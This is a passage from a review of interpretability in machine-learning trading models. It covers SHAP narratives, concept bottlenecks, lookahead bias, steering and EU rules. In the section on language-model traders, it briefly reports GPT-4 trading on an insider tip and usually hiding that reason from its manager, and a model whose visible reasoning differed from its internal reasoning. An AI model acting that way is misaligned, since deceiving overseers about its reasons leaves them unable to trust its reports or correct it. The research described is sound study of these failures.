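where $x_i$ is the predictor's value in the past month, $x_t$ its value now, and $\bar x$ and $\sigma^2$ its average and variance. A past month's weight in the forecast is $1/N + \text{relevance}_i/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of past months.

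Suppose there are 100 past months and the predictor is now two standard deviations above its average. A past month when the predictor was one standard deviation above average has a relevance of 2 and a weight of about 3 per cent. A month when it was average has a weight of 1 per cent. A month when it was one standard deviation below average has a weight of about −1 per cent, so a high outcome in that month lowers the forecast. The reader can list the months behind any forecast, but has to remember that some have negative weights.

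When all past months are included, this forecast is identical to that of an ordinary linear regression. The two differ when the method drops the less relevant half of the months. The full version also repeats the calculation with different sets of predictors and averages the results, giving more weight to those that fit better. Each past month still has one overall weight, which makes some problems easier to spot than in most black boxes. When de la Borbolla Monge and colleagues plotted these relevances, for example, they noticed that the mid-1980s hardly counted even in their most turbulent test month, and flagged this as a possible weakness of the method.

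The models were trained on data from 1980–2013 and tested on data from 2014–2025. The full version had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 21.3 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for linear regression and −5.0 per cent for a neural network. A version that used all the predictors at once and dropped half the months scored −6.8 per cent, so the improvement over regression seems to come from combining different sets of predictors.

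The network was a weak benchmark because it had about 26,000 parameters to fit and only about 300 observations. In tests on artificial data, regression beat the network in all eight scenarios when there were 600 observations. With 25,000, the network had the higher $R^2$ only in the two scenarios where three to five inputs interacted at once, and only by a small margin (24 against 20 per cent in one, 25 against 23 in the other). Relevance-based prediction was too slow to include in the larger test, since it took about eight minutes with even 1,000 observations.

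### Forecasting through analysts' opinions

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities in the middle of a neural network, and the network computes every forecast from them. Kim and colleagues' Consensus-Bottleneck Asset Pricing Model, which applies this to stocks, uses nine measures of professional analysts' collective opinion of a company. These include the earnings per share the analysts expect, how much they disagree, and whether they have recently changed their recommendations to buy or sell.

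A network with two hidden layers turns the company and economic data into estimates of the nine measures, $\hat C_1$ to $\hat C_9$. The forecast is then a weighted sum of these estimates:

$$\hat r = a + b_1\hat C_1 + \dots + b_9\hat C_9$$

The analysts' actual figures are not inputs. The network only sees them in training, where it minimises

$$\text{error in returns} + \lambda \times \text{total error in the nine measures}$$

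If $\lambda$ is zero, the nine quantities can be anything and the model is an ordinary network. As $\lambda$ rises, they have to resemble the measures they are named after.

The data cover 4,683 American companies from 1994 to 2023, with 605,722 monthly observations. A separate network, called an autoencoder, first compresses the 123 economic series into 32 numbers. Kim and colleagues retrained the model every year on all earlier data except the latest two years, which they used to decide when to stop training, and they made test forecasts from 2013 to 2022. These are the out-of-sample $R^2$ values for returns, in per cent:

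| Forecast horizon | Ordinary network ($\lambda=0$) | $\lambda=0.3$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.72 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| 3 months | 3.37 | 3.35 | 3.95 |
| 6 months | 4.34 | 6.56 | 5.95 |
| 12 months | 7.63 | 10.46 | 9.37 |

Making the model readable reduces and eventually destroys the accuracy of one-month forecasts, but it improves accuracy at six and twelve months. Kim and colleagues argue that this is because analysts think several quarters ahead, so learning their opinions steers the network towards lasting facts about a company and away from noise. Over a month, noise dominates and the extra task interferes with forecasting.

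They also used the annual forecasts to buy the top tenth of stocks and bet against the bottom tenth, rebalancing every month. The Sharpe ratio was 1.10 for the ordinary network and 1.44 with $\lambda=0.3$. With trading costs of 0.5 per cent of the amount traded, the ratios fell to 0.88 and 1.22. Over ten years a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.3, so the gap between the two models could be due to chance, although the readable versions did better than the ordinary network at every value of $\lambda$.

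The annual $R^2$ values are less impressive than they look, partly because they are measured against a forecast of zero instead of the average return. If stocks return 10 per cent a year on average with a standard deviation of 40, always forecasting 10 per cent scores 5.9 per cent on this measure without any knowledge of individual companies. The test also contains only ten separate years, in which most stocks rose and fell together. An appendix table gives the ordinary network's annual score as 4.34 per cent instead of 7.63, but this may be a copying error, because 4.34 is also its six-month score.

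A bigger concern is that Kim and colleagues chose 32 numbers for the economic summary because that size gave the best out-of-sample results, so the test data influenced the headline figure. The annual $R^2$ at $\lambda=0.3$ was −7.86 per cent with 8 numbers, 3.70 per cent with 16 and 4.44 per cent with 64. The advantage over the ordinary network is more robust than the $R^2$ itself. It was about three percentage points with 16, 32 and 64 numbers, although the ordinary network did better with 8.

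Readability improved annual forecasts only when an autoencoder, a part of the model that nobody can read, compressed the economic data. Without the autoencoder, or with a standard linear compression method in its place, making the model more readable by raising $\lambda$ reduced accuracy even at twelve months.

### What the names can hide

A reader can see, for example, that the model expects a lower return on a stock because it expects analysts to disagree about that stock. In a regression of returns on the nine estimates, the coefficient on disagreement is −0.63. Raising that estimate by 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, therefore lowers the expected annual return by about 6 percentage points if the other estimates stay the same. The network doesn't reveal why the model expects analysts to disagree. Each published forecast is the average of ten separately trained networks, so the reader has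 ten weighted sums to examine.

The names are accurate for only some quantities. At $\lambda=1$, the model accounts for 71 per cent of the variation in analysts' expected earnings per share and 39 per cent of the variation in their disagreement. For changes in recommendation the figure is −0.16 per cent, so the estimate contains no useful information about what analysts did. Yet in the same regression this estimate has the largest coefficient, −3.91, and the largest t-statistic, −6.67. Analysts' actual changes in recommendation have a small positive coefficient.

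This quantity predicts returns, but whatever it contains is not what its name suggests. The training rule does little to prevent this. If the network can't predict a measure, its safest estimate is nearly constant, and adding a tiny variation that helps to forecast returns hardly increases the estimate's error. With a coefficient of −3.91, a variation of 0.02 moves the return forecast by about 8 percentage points.

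Kim and colleagues acknowledge that poorly matched quantities probably contain other information, and they advise readers to consider each coefficient together with how well the model reproduces the measure. This is sensible, but only four of the nine measures have a match above 35 per cent. At $\lambda=0.3$, where annual forecasts were best, the match is worse for nearly all of them.

Even when the names in a model are accurate, the explanations people draw from them can be doubtful. The model's forecasts separated good stocks from bad ones best among companies with low expected earnings per share, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the model filters out analysts' excessive optimism. But many companies with low expected earnings are small and unprofitable, and their returns may simply differ more from one another.

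### The cost in accuracy

The comparisons so far do not point to a single cost. The first row of this table gives the share of correct directions, and the others give out-of-sample $R^2$:

| Study | Forecast | Simpler or more readable model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirignano and Cont | Next price change | 57–67% | 65–75% |
| Naviglio and Lillo | Return at next trade | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gu, Kelly and Xiu | Monthly stock return | 0.26% | 0.33–0.40% |
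| Kim and colleagues | Monthly stock return | 0.41% | 0.72% |
| Kim and colleagues | Annual stock return | 10.46% | 7.63% |
| De la Borbolla Monge and colleagues | Monthly volatility | 21.3% | −5.0% |

Rudin's premise that readable models can be as accurate as complex ones holds best where data are scarce, as with monthly volatility, because a neural network has too little to learn from. It holds less well for monthly returns on thousands of stocks, where complex models have a small but repeated advantage. Even there, the linear model that Gu, Kelly and Xiu used for comparison was not quite readable, since it started from more than 900 predictors.

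A readable model can be worth using even if its $R^2$ is slightly lower. If returns follow a bell curve around zero, the monthly scores in Kim and colleagues' study imply that the ordinary network predicts the direction correctly 52.7% of the time and the readable version 52.0%. That difference could be worth a lot of money to a large fund that trades thousands of stocks, but a smaller investor might gladly give it up for a model whose failures are easier to diagnose.

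According to the CFA Institute's piece, Rudin trains a black box only as a benchmark, then looks for a readable model that performs nearly as well. This lets the researcher measure the trade-off for the task at hand instead of assuming it. It also helps keep the researcher from giving up on readable models too early when a network beats a linear model, which is only the crudest of them. A short formula with curves, like Naviglio and Lillo's, may close much of the gap.

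## Reasons written by language models

Some quantities in the network that forecasts returns through analysts' opinions have names that do not match what they contain. Explanations in full sentences can mislead even more easily, because a language model can write a plausible paragraph about almost any forecast. In some systems the language model only puts into words an explanation of another model's forecast, while in others it makes the forecast itself and states its own reasons.

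### Putting SHAP values into words

*Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* tested Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in the first role. The researchers fitted a tree model to 30 characteristics of American stocks, such as momentum, volatility and trading volume, to forecast the next month's returns. For each month, they averaged each input's absolute SHAP values over all stocks and converted the averages into percentage shares. They then asked Qwen3-32B to describe how these shares had changed over six months.

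The language model received the evidence in three versions, each more processed than the last. The first had only the raw monthly shares. The second added each input's total change, slope and a label for whether it was rising or falling, all calculated by an ordinary program. The third also listed which inputs had overtaken others, for example if momentum began the six months with a smaller share than volatility and ended with a larger one.

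Along with its text, the language model had to record every factual claim in a fixed format, with the input, the statement about it, the value and the identifier of the supporting evidence. A program compared these records with the correct values:

| Evidence supplied | Correct claims | Correct trends | Correct overtakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw monthly shares | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Plus calculated trends | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
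| Plus calculated overtakings | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100% |

The overall error rate fell from 30 per cent to 10 per cent when the program calculated the trends in advance, and to 0.4 per cent when it also supplied the answers about overtaking. The first change nearly eliminated mistakes about trends, but mistakes about overtaking remained common until the second. By the third level, the language model mostly had to copy the answers it was given. The results are a good argument for leaving arithmetic to an ordinary program, but they don't show that the language model understood the SHAP values.

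The 34 per cent score for trends probably overstates how badly the model read the raw numbers. A slope is almost never exactly zero, so guessing "rising" or "falling" at random should score about 50 per cent. Some of the failures may have been omissions. In a later check of narratives based on the fullest evidence, every text the program had counted as a failure reported the change in an input's share but made no separate claim about its trend.

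The program checked only the records, so the researchers tested the sentences separately. They had another language model, Claude Opus 5, read 400 narratives without the evidence and judge which way the input's share had moved, and it was right 399 times. It also gave the narratives only about 2 out of 5 for combining the evidence into an interpretation, so they were accurate but read more like lists than interpretations.

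### What an accurate narrative can still get wrong

Even an accurate narrative has the weaknesses of the SHAP values it describes. If the software has divided credit arbitrarily between two nearly identical inputs, the narrative will present that division as a fact about the model.

Explanations in ordinary language can also mislead. The researchers fitted the stock model to data up to 2009 and did not retrain it for the test period, 2012 to 2023. A sentence such as "the model now relies more on momentum" can only mean that the stocks' characteristics had changed, but a reader could easily think the model had learned something new. The monthly shares come from absolute values, so a rising share for momentum does not show whether momentum was pushing forecasts up or down.

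The narrative is even less informative about the market. The stock model's ranking of stocks had an average correlation of 0.036 with their actual ranking the next month, so the forecast ranks accounted for roughly 0.1 per cent of the variation in the actual ones. Even a perfect account of why the model preferred one stock to another would therefore contain almost no information about why that stock then rose or fell.

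Readers may prefer narratives that include information with little predictive value. The researchers added a comparison with similar past periods to some narratives, and ten people with an interest in investing rated these higher, at 3.62 out of 5 against 3.16 for the others. With only 20 ratings of each version, this preference is uncertain. When the researchers used the five most similar periods to predict the market's next monthly return, the average error was 4.00 percentage points, only slightly below the 4.04 for five periods chosen at random.

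### When the language model makes the forecast

*TradingAgents (2024)* describes a team of language-model agents that trade stocks, and presents their plain-language reasoning as a major advantage over other deep-learning systems. The agents' log helps with debugging because it records which tools they used. However, the reasons in the log are part of the model's output and may not be what produced the decision.

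A language model calculates each piece of text from everything that precedes it. If it states its decision before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the decision. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the decision, but so can anything in the prompt, such as a company's name, even if the reasons never mention it. Training doesn't solve this problem. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model traders, points out that when developers reward a model for profitable trades, the reward also shapes the reasoning text, which therefore isn't a record of how the model decided.

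Asking a language model for reasons can change its decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap! (2026)* gave language models choices between risky options. Most chose more rationally when they also had to write a one-sentence explanation. When asked for a long mathematical explanation instead, they often chose less rationally than with the short one.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' stated reasons with their SHAP values. Four small open models estimated the chances of bankruptcy, loan repayment and licence expiry from tables of data. The researchers also asked each model whether each input would raise, lower or not affect the estimate, and why. Depending on the model, the answers matched the direction in its own SHAP values for 29 to 57 per cent of inputs, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. The researchers suspect that the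 models were responding to words like "cash" and "profit" in the inputs' names. However, the models could barely do the task, and the question was about an input's general effect, not its effect on a particular estimate, so the result is weak evidence about today's best models.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to market forecasting. Google's Gemma-2-9B was given articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and predicted whether each would raise or lower 14 economic and market quantities. It also generated ratings of how much weight it gave to each of 46 topics, such as inflation or leverage. These ratings were significantly correlated with the topics' measured influence inside the network for ten of the quantities but not for the other four, which included the interest rates on Treasury bills and top-rated corporate bonds.

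Partial agreement is a better description of this result than the "stark disconnect" in the paper's abstract. Averaging over two decades of articles made the comparison more lenient, because a model could report its reasons correctly on average while misreporting them for individual articles. However, using separate prompts for the forecasts and the stated weights made it stricter.

Larger models have similar problems. Ren and colleagues describe Alpha Arena, in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency contracts with real money and gave a justification and a confidence score for every trade. The confidence scores did not track performance, and in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. In an older experiment, GPT-4 received an insider tip while under pressure to make money. Most of the time it traded on the tip, and it usually concealed the reason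 for the trade when it reported to its manager.

Researchers can learn what a decision depends on without trusting the stated reasons. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) delayed agents' decisions by several days and found that performance got worse, which suggests that the agents were using current information rather than trading at random. It also used a language model to sort the agents' stated reasons into categories, but this describes only what the agents wrote.

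Even sincere reasons can overlook something important. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents (2026)* found that a model favoured pairs of stocks that moved closely together, because it considered each company separately. Each argument might have been sound, but the two purchases were largely the same bet. Better-looking reasoning also does not guarantee better trades. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading (2026)*, long debates between agents could lower returns even when the reasoning got the highest possible quality score.

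### Remembering past prices

Suppose a language model trained on text up to 2025 is asked whether to buy a stock in March 2020. Its training data may include what happened next. The model can still write a convincing argument about the company's debts and customers, and nobody can tell from the argument whether the forecast came from analysis or memory.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts (2025)* gives the example of a government loan to Kodak. A model's training text probably includes both the announcement and the next day's reports that the stock had soared, so the model can "predict" the rise from the headline. Models can also recall numbers accurately. According to *Look-Ahead-Bench (2026)*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o could recall closing values of the S&P 500 to within 1 per cent for dates covered by its training, but made much larger errors for later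 dates.

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, tested how much language models' knowledge of later events affects their reasoning. Fifteen models received monthly snapshots of American economic data, containing only figures published by then, and wrote eight trading hypotheses for each. Each snapshot had the correct date, no date or a date wrong by five and a half years. Jia measured how much more often a model expected falling prices in crisis months, such as those after September 2008, than in calm years.

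All six models from the 2026 generation became more pessimistic about crisis months when they were given the date, so they were not reasoning only from the data. When the date was false, their pessimism and their explanations followed the false date. In the most affected models, at least 86 per cent of the answers mentioned the false year, and up to 77 per cent referred to recognisable events. Four of the five models from 2025 showed the effect, but none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. Newer models are therefore not safer in this respect. The test detects knowledge of what a period was like, which need not include the price of any particular stock.

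Leakage can have a large effect on backtests. Ren and colleagues cite a study, *Profit Mirage*, in which the Sharpe ratios of language-model trading agents fell by 51 to 62 per cent once the test period moved past the end of their training data. A harder market could explain some of this fall. They also describe models trained only on text available before each test year, which prevents leakage. A portfolio based on these models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. At least 54 to 62 per cent of the apparent performance was therefore genuine. The rest could be due to leakage, or the unrestricted models could simply be better at understanding news.

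Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leakage in the stated reasons. Their method splits an explanation into separate claims, finds the earliest date each could have been known, and uses Shapley values to estimate how much each claim affected the forecast. They applied it to three language models answering general forecasting questions. When the models were told to ignore later events, leaked claims made up 1.0 to 5.2 per cent of total influence. Adding a web search restricted to earlier dates raised this to between 4.7 and 13.1 per cent, because later information got past the date filter.

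These percentages cover only what the models wrote. A model that has memorized a stock's rise but cites its low price relative to earnings would score zero. The method is useful for finding leaks, but a low score does not rule them out.

Telling a model to forget doesn't reliably work either. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade? (2026)* replaces the names of companies and products with codes, which should make memories harder to use, but Ren and colleagues cite evidence that models can work out hidden names and dates from small clues. The cleanest test uses events from after training ended, although such tests are often short. One that they describe lasted just 24 trading days, during which the S&P 500 fell by 6.9 per cent and only one of nine models made money.

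### Looking inside a language model

Another way to avoid relying on stated reasons is to examine the network's internal calculations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) applies it to financial text. Tatsat and Shater work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, and the trade publication Risk.net published the work in September 2026. They describe it as, to their knowledge, the first application in finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already discussed the approach for financial services.

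Inside a language model, a long list of numbers represents the text at each point. Each number plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so nobody can interpret it alone. Tatsat and Shater use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns this list $x$ into a much longer list $h$ and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,h$$

Training minimises

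$$\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 + \alpha\sum_j |h_j|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second, like the penalty in a sparse linear model, pushes most entries of $h$ to zero. The few entries that remain active for a given text are called features, and each often corresponds to a recognisable theme.

The autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2B had 16,384 features. Tatsat and Shater labelled them by increasing one feature at a time while asking the model to define the word "X". When they increased feature 471, the model defined "X" as the credit or financial risk of an organisation.

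Steering, which means increasing a feature while the model is running, also changes the model's answers. Tatsat and Shater asked the model to sort financial statements into five categories from very negative to very positive, and compared its answers with people's labels. Steering feature 471 raised the number of correct "very positive" answers from 654 to 953. It also cut the number of neutral statements that the model wrongly called "somewhat positive" from 132 to 36. Tatsat and Shater don't report what happens when they steer an unrelated feature by the same amount, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is specific to the credit-risk feature.

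The experiment closest to trading used a small decision tree to predict whether a stock would rise or fall, based on features from news headlines. A person can follow the tree's rules, which relied on features for financial terms, ticker symbols and place names. The tree tended to predict a rise when ticker symbols were prominent, but that isn't an economic reason and could be a quirk of the dataset. Tatsat and Shater discuss the rules but don't give an accuracy figure, so how well the tree predicts is unknown.

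They also tried to locate the parts of GPT-2, a much older model, that complete sentences such as "If a company's revenue grows steadily, its stock price will likely". Their method swaps internal values between a correct and an incorrect version of the sentence, which by their description differ only in the last word, "increase" or "decrease". GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its internal values before that word are the same in both versions, and swapping them can't show how the model produces the word.

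Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that steering a feature can change one aspect of a model's behavior at a time. They asked Gemma-2-9B to choose between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. The model eventually chose the worse project when the prompt told it to be more and more risk-averse, but it always chose the better one when the researchers increased a risk-aversion feature instead.

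The researchers also used steering to correct a mistake. Gemma predicted that Treasury bill rates would rise during the 2008 crisis because investors would rush to buy safe assets, but heavy buying raises the price of the bills and lowers the rate. Increasing a feature for central-bank bond purchases made the model predict a fall and mention the central bank's response, so the feature affects both the forecast and the stated reason. The result is weaker evidence that steering can improve forecasts, because the researchers already knew how central banks had responded in 2008.

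Finally, they used the features to predict stock returns from company news. A portfolio based on 7,278 features with financial labels had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for one based on the model's original, unreadable numbers. Leakage could have inflated both figures, but labelling the inputs evidently did not make the forecasts worse. A person would still struggle to follow a formula with 7,278 inputs, but a portfolio based on only the 50 most predictive features had a ratio of 3.84.

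### Networks trained on prices alone

There seems to be no comparable work on trading networks that learn only from prices or order books. Tatsat and Shater use text in all their experiments and leave combining it with financial time series to future research. Ren and colleagues survey language-model traders, so the internal studies they cover also examine language models.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require text, so a researcher could train one on the internal values of Sirignano and Cont's order-book network. The hard part would be labelling the features. A person can label a language model's feature by reading the passages that activate it and seeing what they have in common. For the order-book network, they would have to compare stretches of trading, each with thousands of price changes. The researcher could first check whether a feature tracks something familiar, such as the imbalance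 between the queues at the best quotes. A feature that matched nothing familiar might be the most interesting, but also the hardest to describe.

The researcher could steer the network as one would a language model, by increasing the feature and seeing how the forecast changes. For a network with only 40 inputs, plots like Naviglio and Lillo's are probably easier. But those plots can't show what a network with a memory has retained from two hours of trading, so examining the internals could help most with such networks.

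## From forecast to trade, and who must be able to explain it

Even if researchers could label every feature inside a trading network, they would have explained only its forecasts. To turn a forecast into a trade, a firm needs other rules and models to set how much to buy, how much it may hold and how to carry out the order. These rules and models can affect the result more than the forecast does.

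### One forecast, one trade

Suppose a $10 million fund has a network that forecasts a 0.10 per cent return over the next day for an $80 stock. Relative to a baseline of zero, SHAP attributes 0.08 percentage points of this to recent buying, 0.03 to momentum and −0.01 to everything else. Suppose also that the attribution is completely accurate.

To decide how much to buy, the fund uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. For a small forecast return it is approximately

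$$f = \frac{\text{forecast return}}{\text{variance of the return}}$$

where $f$ is the bet as a multiple of the fund's capital. A second model estimates the stock's daily volatility at 2 per cent, so $f = 0.001/0.02^2 = 2.5$, which would mean a position of $25 million. That would be reckless with such an uncertain forecast, so the fund takes a tenth of it, or $2.5 million. A risk limit then cuts the position to $1.6 million, or 20,000 shares.

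An order book like the one shown earlier has only 600 shares for sale within the first few cents. A third program therefore splits the order into small pieces and buys over an hour. The buying pushes the price up, and the fund pays $80.04 on average. The next day the price falls by 1 per cent to $79.20, and the fund sells at an average of $79.16. It loses 88 cents a share, or $17,600. The price fall accounts for $16,000 of this and the cost of trading for $1,600.

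The SHAP values explain almost none of the loss. If returns follow a bell curve around the forecast, the price falls by 1 per cent or more on about 29 days in 100, so this move was not unusual. The amount at stake depended on the volatility estimate and the risk limit. If the second model had estimated volatility at 1 per cent, the sizing rule would have produced a target of $10 million instead of $2.5 million, with the same forecast and the same SHAP values.

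The trade would have earned nothing even if the forecast had been exactly right, because a rise of 0.10 per cent is 8 cents a share and trading cost 8 cents a share. The fund's clearest mistake was to use a sizing rule that ignores trading costs, and nobody could find that mistake by studying the network. *The Stack Inversion* similarly criticises research on trading systems for "algo-centrism", an overemphasis on algorithms at the expense of the other layers they depend on.

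### A stress test of the whole system

In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems*, Deza, Travers and colleagues (2021) examined how changes in a model's inputs affect its trades as well as its forecasts. They cite 2020 losses at quantitative hedge funds whose machine-learning models supposedly hedged too little at first and then overcompensated. They name no funds and give no source for this account.

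One trading system covered eight randomly chosen companies in the S&P 500, including Autodesk, Celanese and Charter Communications. A neural network took as input past price moves and 13 measures of recent tweets about each company, such as the share that were positive. It forecast each stock's return from the market's open to its close as a distribution, with a mean, a standard deviation and a number for how common extreme returns are. One trading rule bought at the open whenever the forecast mean was above zero and sold at the close. A stricter rule bought only if the forecast mean was at least one standard deviation above the stock's recent average return.

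Some versions also used a form of the Kelly criterion based on past trades:

$$f = W - \frac{1-W}{R}$$

Here $W$ is the share of trades that made money and $R$ is the ratio of gains to losses. If $R$ is 1 and $W$ drops from 55 to 52 per cent, the bet shrinks from 10 to 4 per cent of capital. The latest forecast does not appear in this formula, so explaining the forecast cannot explain the size of the bet.

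The stress test uses gradients, which measure how much an output changes when one input changes slightly. Anyone with access to the network can calculate them exactly. The tester first chooses a target, such as raising the forecast mean. The program then finds the input with the largest gradient and moves it a small step in the direction that raises the mean. If that step would take the input outside its historical range, the program tries the input with the next largest gradient instead. It repeats this for every day of input data and for a set number of rounds. The resulting inputs each look ordinary but together produce a different forecast.

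Deza and colleagues altered the forecast and then checked how the returns changed. The program does not search directly for inputs that lose money, because when a trading rule has a threshold, a slight change in the forecast usually doesn't change the trade, so the search has no gradient to follow.

Their headline example is a version of the Celanese strategy whose return fell from 21.3 to 7.7 per cent. They call this a decrease of almost a third, but the return fell to about a third of its original level. They contrast it with an Autodesk strategy whose return rose from 2.2 to 10.3 per cent under what they call less adverse conditions. According to their full results, however, both changes came from lowering the forecast's standard deviation, so a tester who chooses the manipulation cannot control whether it reduces the return.

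Averaging their published returns over the eight stocks gives a better idea of the typical effect. These are total returns over about 95 test days, without Kelly sizing:

| Change to the forecast | Buy if forecast is positive | Buy only if forecast is strong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Higher mean | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Lower mean | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Higher standard deviation | 10.3% | 4.6% |
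| Lower standard deviation | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Raising the mean nearly wiped out the stricter rule's return by triggering trades the rule would otherwise have avoided. The results for the simpler rule are harder to interpret. Raising the mean and lowering it did similar damage, and so did lowering the standard deviation, which the rule doesn't use. Perhaps any change to the inputs worsens this network's forecasts. A comparison with random changes of the same size would settle the question, but Deza and colleagues don't report one.

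The altered inputs may also be less realistic than they look. The program checks each input separately, so nothing in the method ensures that the percentages of positive, neutral and negative tweets add up to 100, as they must. SHAP has the same weakness when it combines a bid and an ask that could never occur together.

The system itself was also fragile. For Charter, the simpler rule returned 12,383 per cent on the training data and 12.2 per cent on the test data, a sign of severe overfitting. Buying and holding the eight stocks would have returned 18.3 per cent on average, more than either rule.

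The study's most useful finding is that a worse forecast does not always lead to a worse trade. When Deza and colleagues raised the mean for Autodesk, the typical forecast error grew by 20 per cent, yet the simpler rule's loss shrank from 11.3 to 8.5 per cent. An error changes a trade only if it moves the forecast across the rule's threshold. A rule that buys on any positive forecast, for instance, still buys if an error lowers the forecast from 4 to 2 per cent. If an error cancels a trade that would have lost money, the fund is better off.

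Later researchers have also looked beyond the forecast. Liang and colleagues, for example, accounted for trading costs when they measured each input's contribution to the Sharpe ratio. Deza and colleagues don't mention such costs in their return calculations.

### What staff at trading firms rely on

Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, drew on interviews with 182 people in the finance industry, 45 of whom were using machine learning for investment, trading or risk management. They conclude that firms adopt these models to reduce their uncertainty about markets but take on a deeper uncertainty because they can't explain the models' predictions.

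Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied how staff at one firm tried to explain the predictions on which its deep neural networks traded. The firm does high-frequency trading, according to a summary by the data consultancy Neudata (Tung, in *Comprehending machine learning explainability*), and the researchers followed it over time. They found that the staff sought explanations by interacting with the system in a particular way, partly thinking of the machine in human terms and partly of people in machine terms. Borch and Min compare this relationship to companionship between humans and other species.

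People who work with a dog every day learn to anticipate it and notice when something is wrong, without knowing anything about its brain. Traders who have watched a system for months may likewise sense when it is behaving oddly, which is a kind of knowledge that SHAP values don't provide. But this familiarity is hard to pass on to an auditor or a new colleague, and some of it may become useless when the firm retrains the network. It can also make people overconfident, since a system that has behaved predictably in calm markets may not do so in a crisis.

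One firm can't represent the whole industry, but the problem seems to persist. Borch's 2026 book *Trading Beyond Understanding*, based on more than a decade of fieldwork, describes firms that build models to generate their trading strategies. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the book, also titled *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), calls such systems increasingly opaque "even to their designers".

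### Who needs which explanation

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* is based on interviews with 20 finance professionals, from executives to regulators. It argues that regulation, budgets and speed also limit what firms can do, so their choice is not simply between accuracy and explainability. The right explanation also depends on who is asking, as the fund's $17,600 loss illustrates.

A trader who could have stopped the purchase needed to know beforehand whether an input was wrong, and whether something had happened that the network's inputs didn't reflect, such as a surprise resignation. SHAP values can help with spotting a wrong input. If most of the forecast comes from an input that jumped a minute ago, the trader can check the data feed. Risk.net's *The AI explainability barrier is lowering* reports that analyses of this kind now take minutes in most cases. That is fast enough for a daily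 forecast but far too slow for a forecast of the next second's price move.

A risk manager investigating the loss has more time but needs more detail, including the exact version of the network, the inputs it received, the volatility estimate, the limits in force and the price of every purchase. With those records, they can rerun the decision and change one step at a time. The cause may lie in how the firm used the model. Cohen and colleagues warn, for example, about training an algorithm on one exchange and using it on another with slightly different conventions. They also mention the World Economic Forum's concern that people may lose the skill to challenge machine-learning systems.

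An investor choosing a fund has little use for an explanation of a single trade. It is more useful to know whether the strategy does anything that a cheap, simple rule would not, and under what conditions the manager would stop using the model. The investor can test the first from the fund's returns alone. Borch's *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* draws on 213 interviews to study the conflicts of interest and gaps in knowledge that arise when people delegate trading decisions, as an investor does to a manager and the manager does to a model. The investor should treat SHAP charts selected by the manager as marketing.

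A supervisor has to consider a trade's effect on everyone else in the market. A profitable trade that the firm can explain perfectly may still be manipulation. In April 2026 the Dutch financial markets authority, the AFM, warned that AI trading systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026). A supervisor who examined each firm's model separately could miss a problem that arises only from how the models react to each other.

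### European rules on algorithmic trading

In the European Union, the main law on investment services, MiFID II, covers algorithmic trading, and a more detailed regulation, RTS 6, sets out what firms must do. Whether these rules apply to a forecasting model depends on how its forecasts are used. ESMA (2026), the EU's securities markets supervisor, says in a briefing that using a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, provided that no algorithm carries out the trade either. If a computer sets the price, timing or quantity of the order, the rules apply even if a person must approve it. The fund in the example would therefore be covered because of its sizing and execution programs, however simple its forecasting model was.

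The British government's online copy of RTS 6, under the heading *General organisational requirements*, contains these duties among others:

| Duty | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Explain | Ensure that compliance staff have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate, and keep them in contact with people who know the details |
| Test | Test algorithms away from the live system before using or substantially updating them, check that they do nothing unintended and still work in stressed markets, and validate them every year |
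| Monitor | Have the trader in charge and an independent risk function watch all algorithmic trading in real time |
| Limit and stop | Block orders whose price, value or size is out of bounds, switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person re-enables it, and be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |

The duty to explain is by far the vaguest of these duties. Nobody has to explain an individual forecast or give an economic reason why a pattern should continue. Firms must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, but this doesn't explain why the trade was made.

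ESMA interprets the duty more broadly. It takes the requirement of a general understanding to imply that trading algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. But the briefing is not binding, and it doesn't define "explainable" or recommend a method. A firm could argue that a clear description of the inputs, the forecasting target and the limits is enough, without SHAP values.

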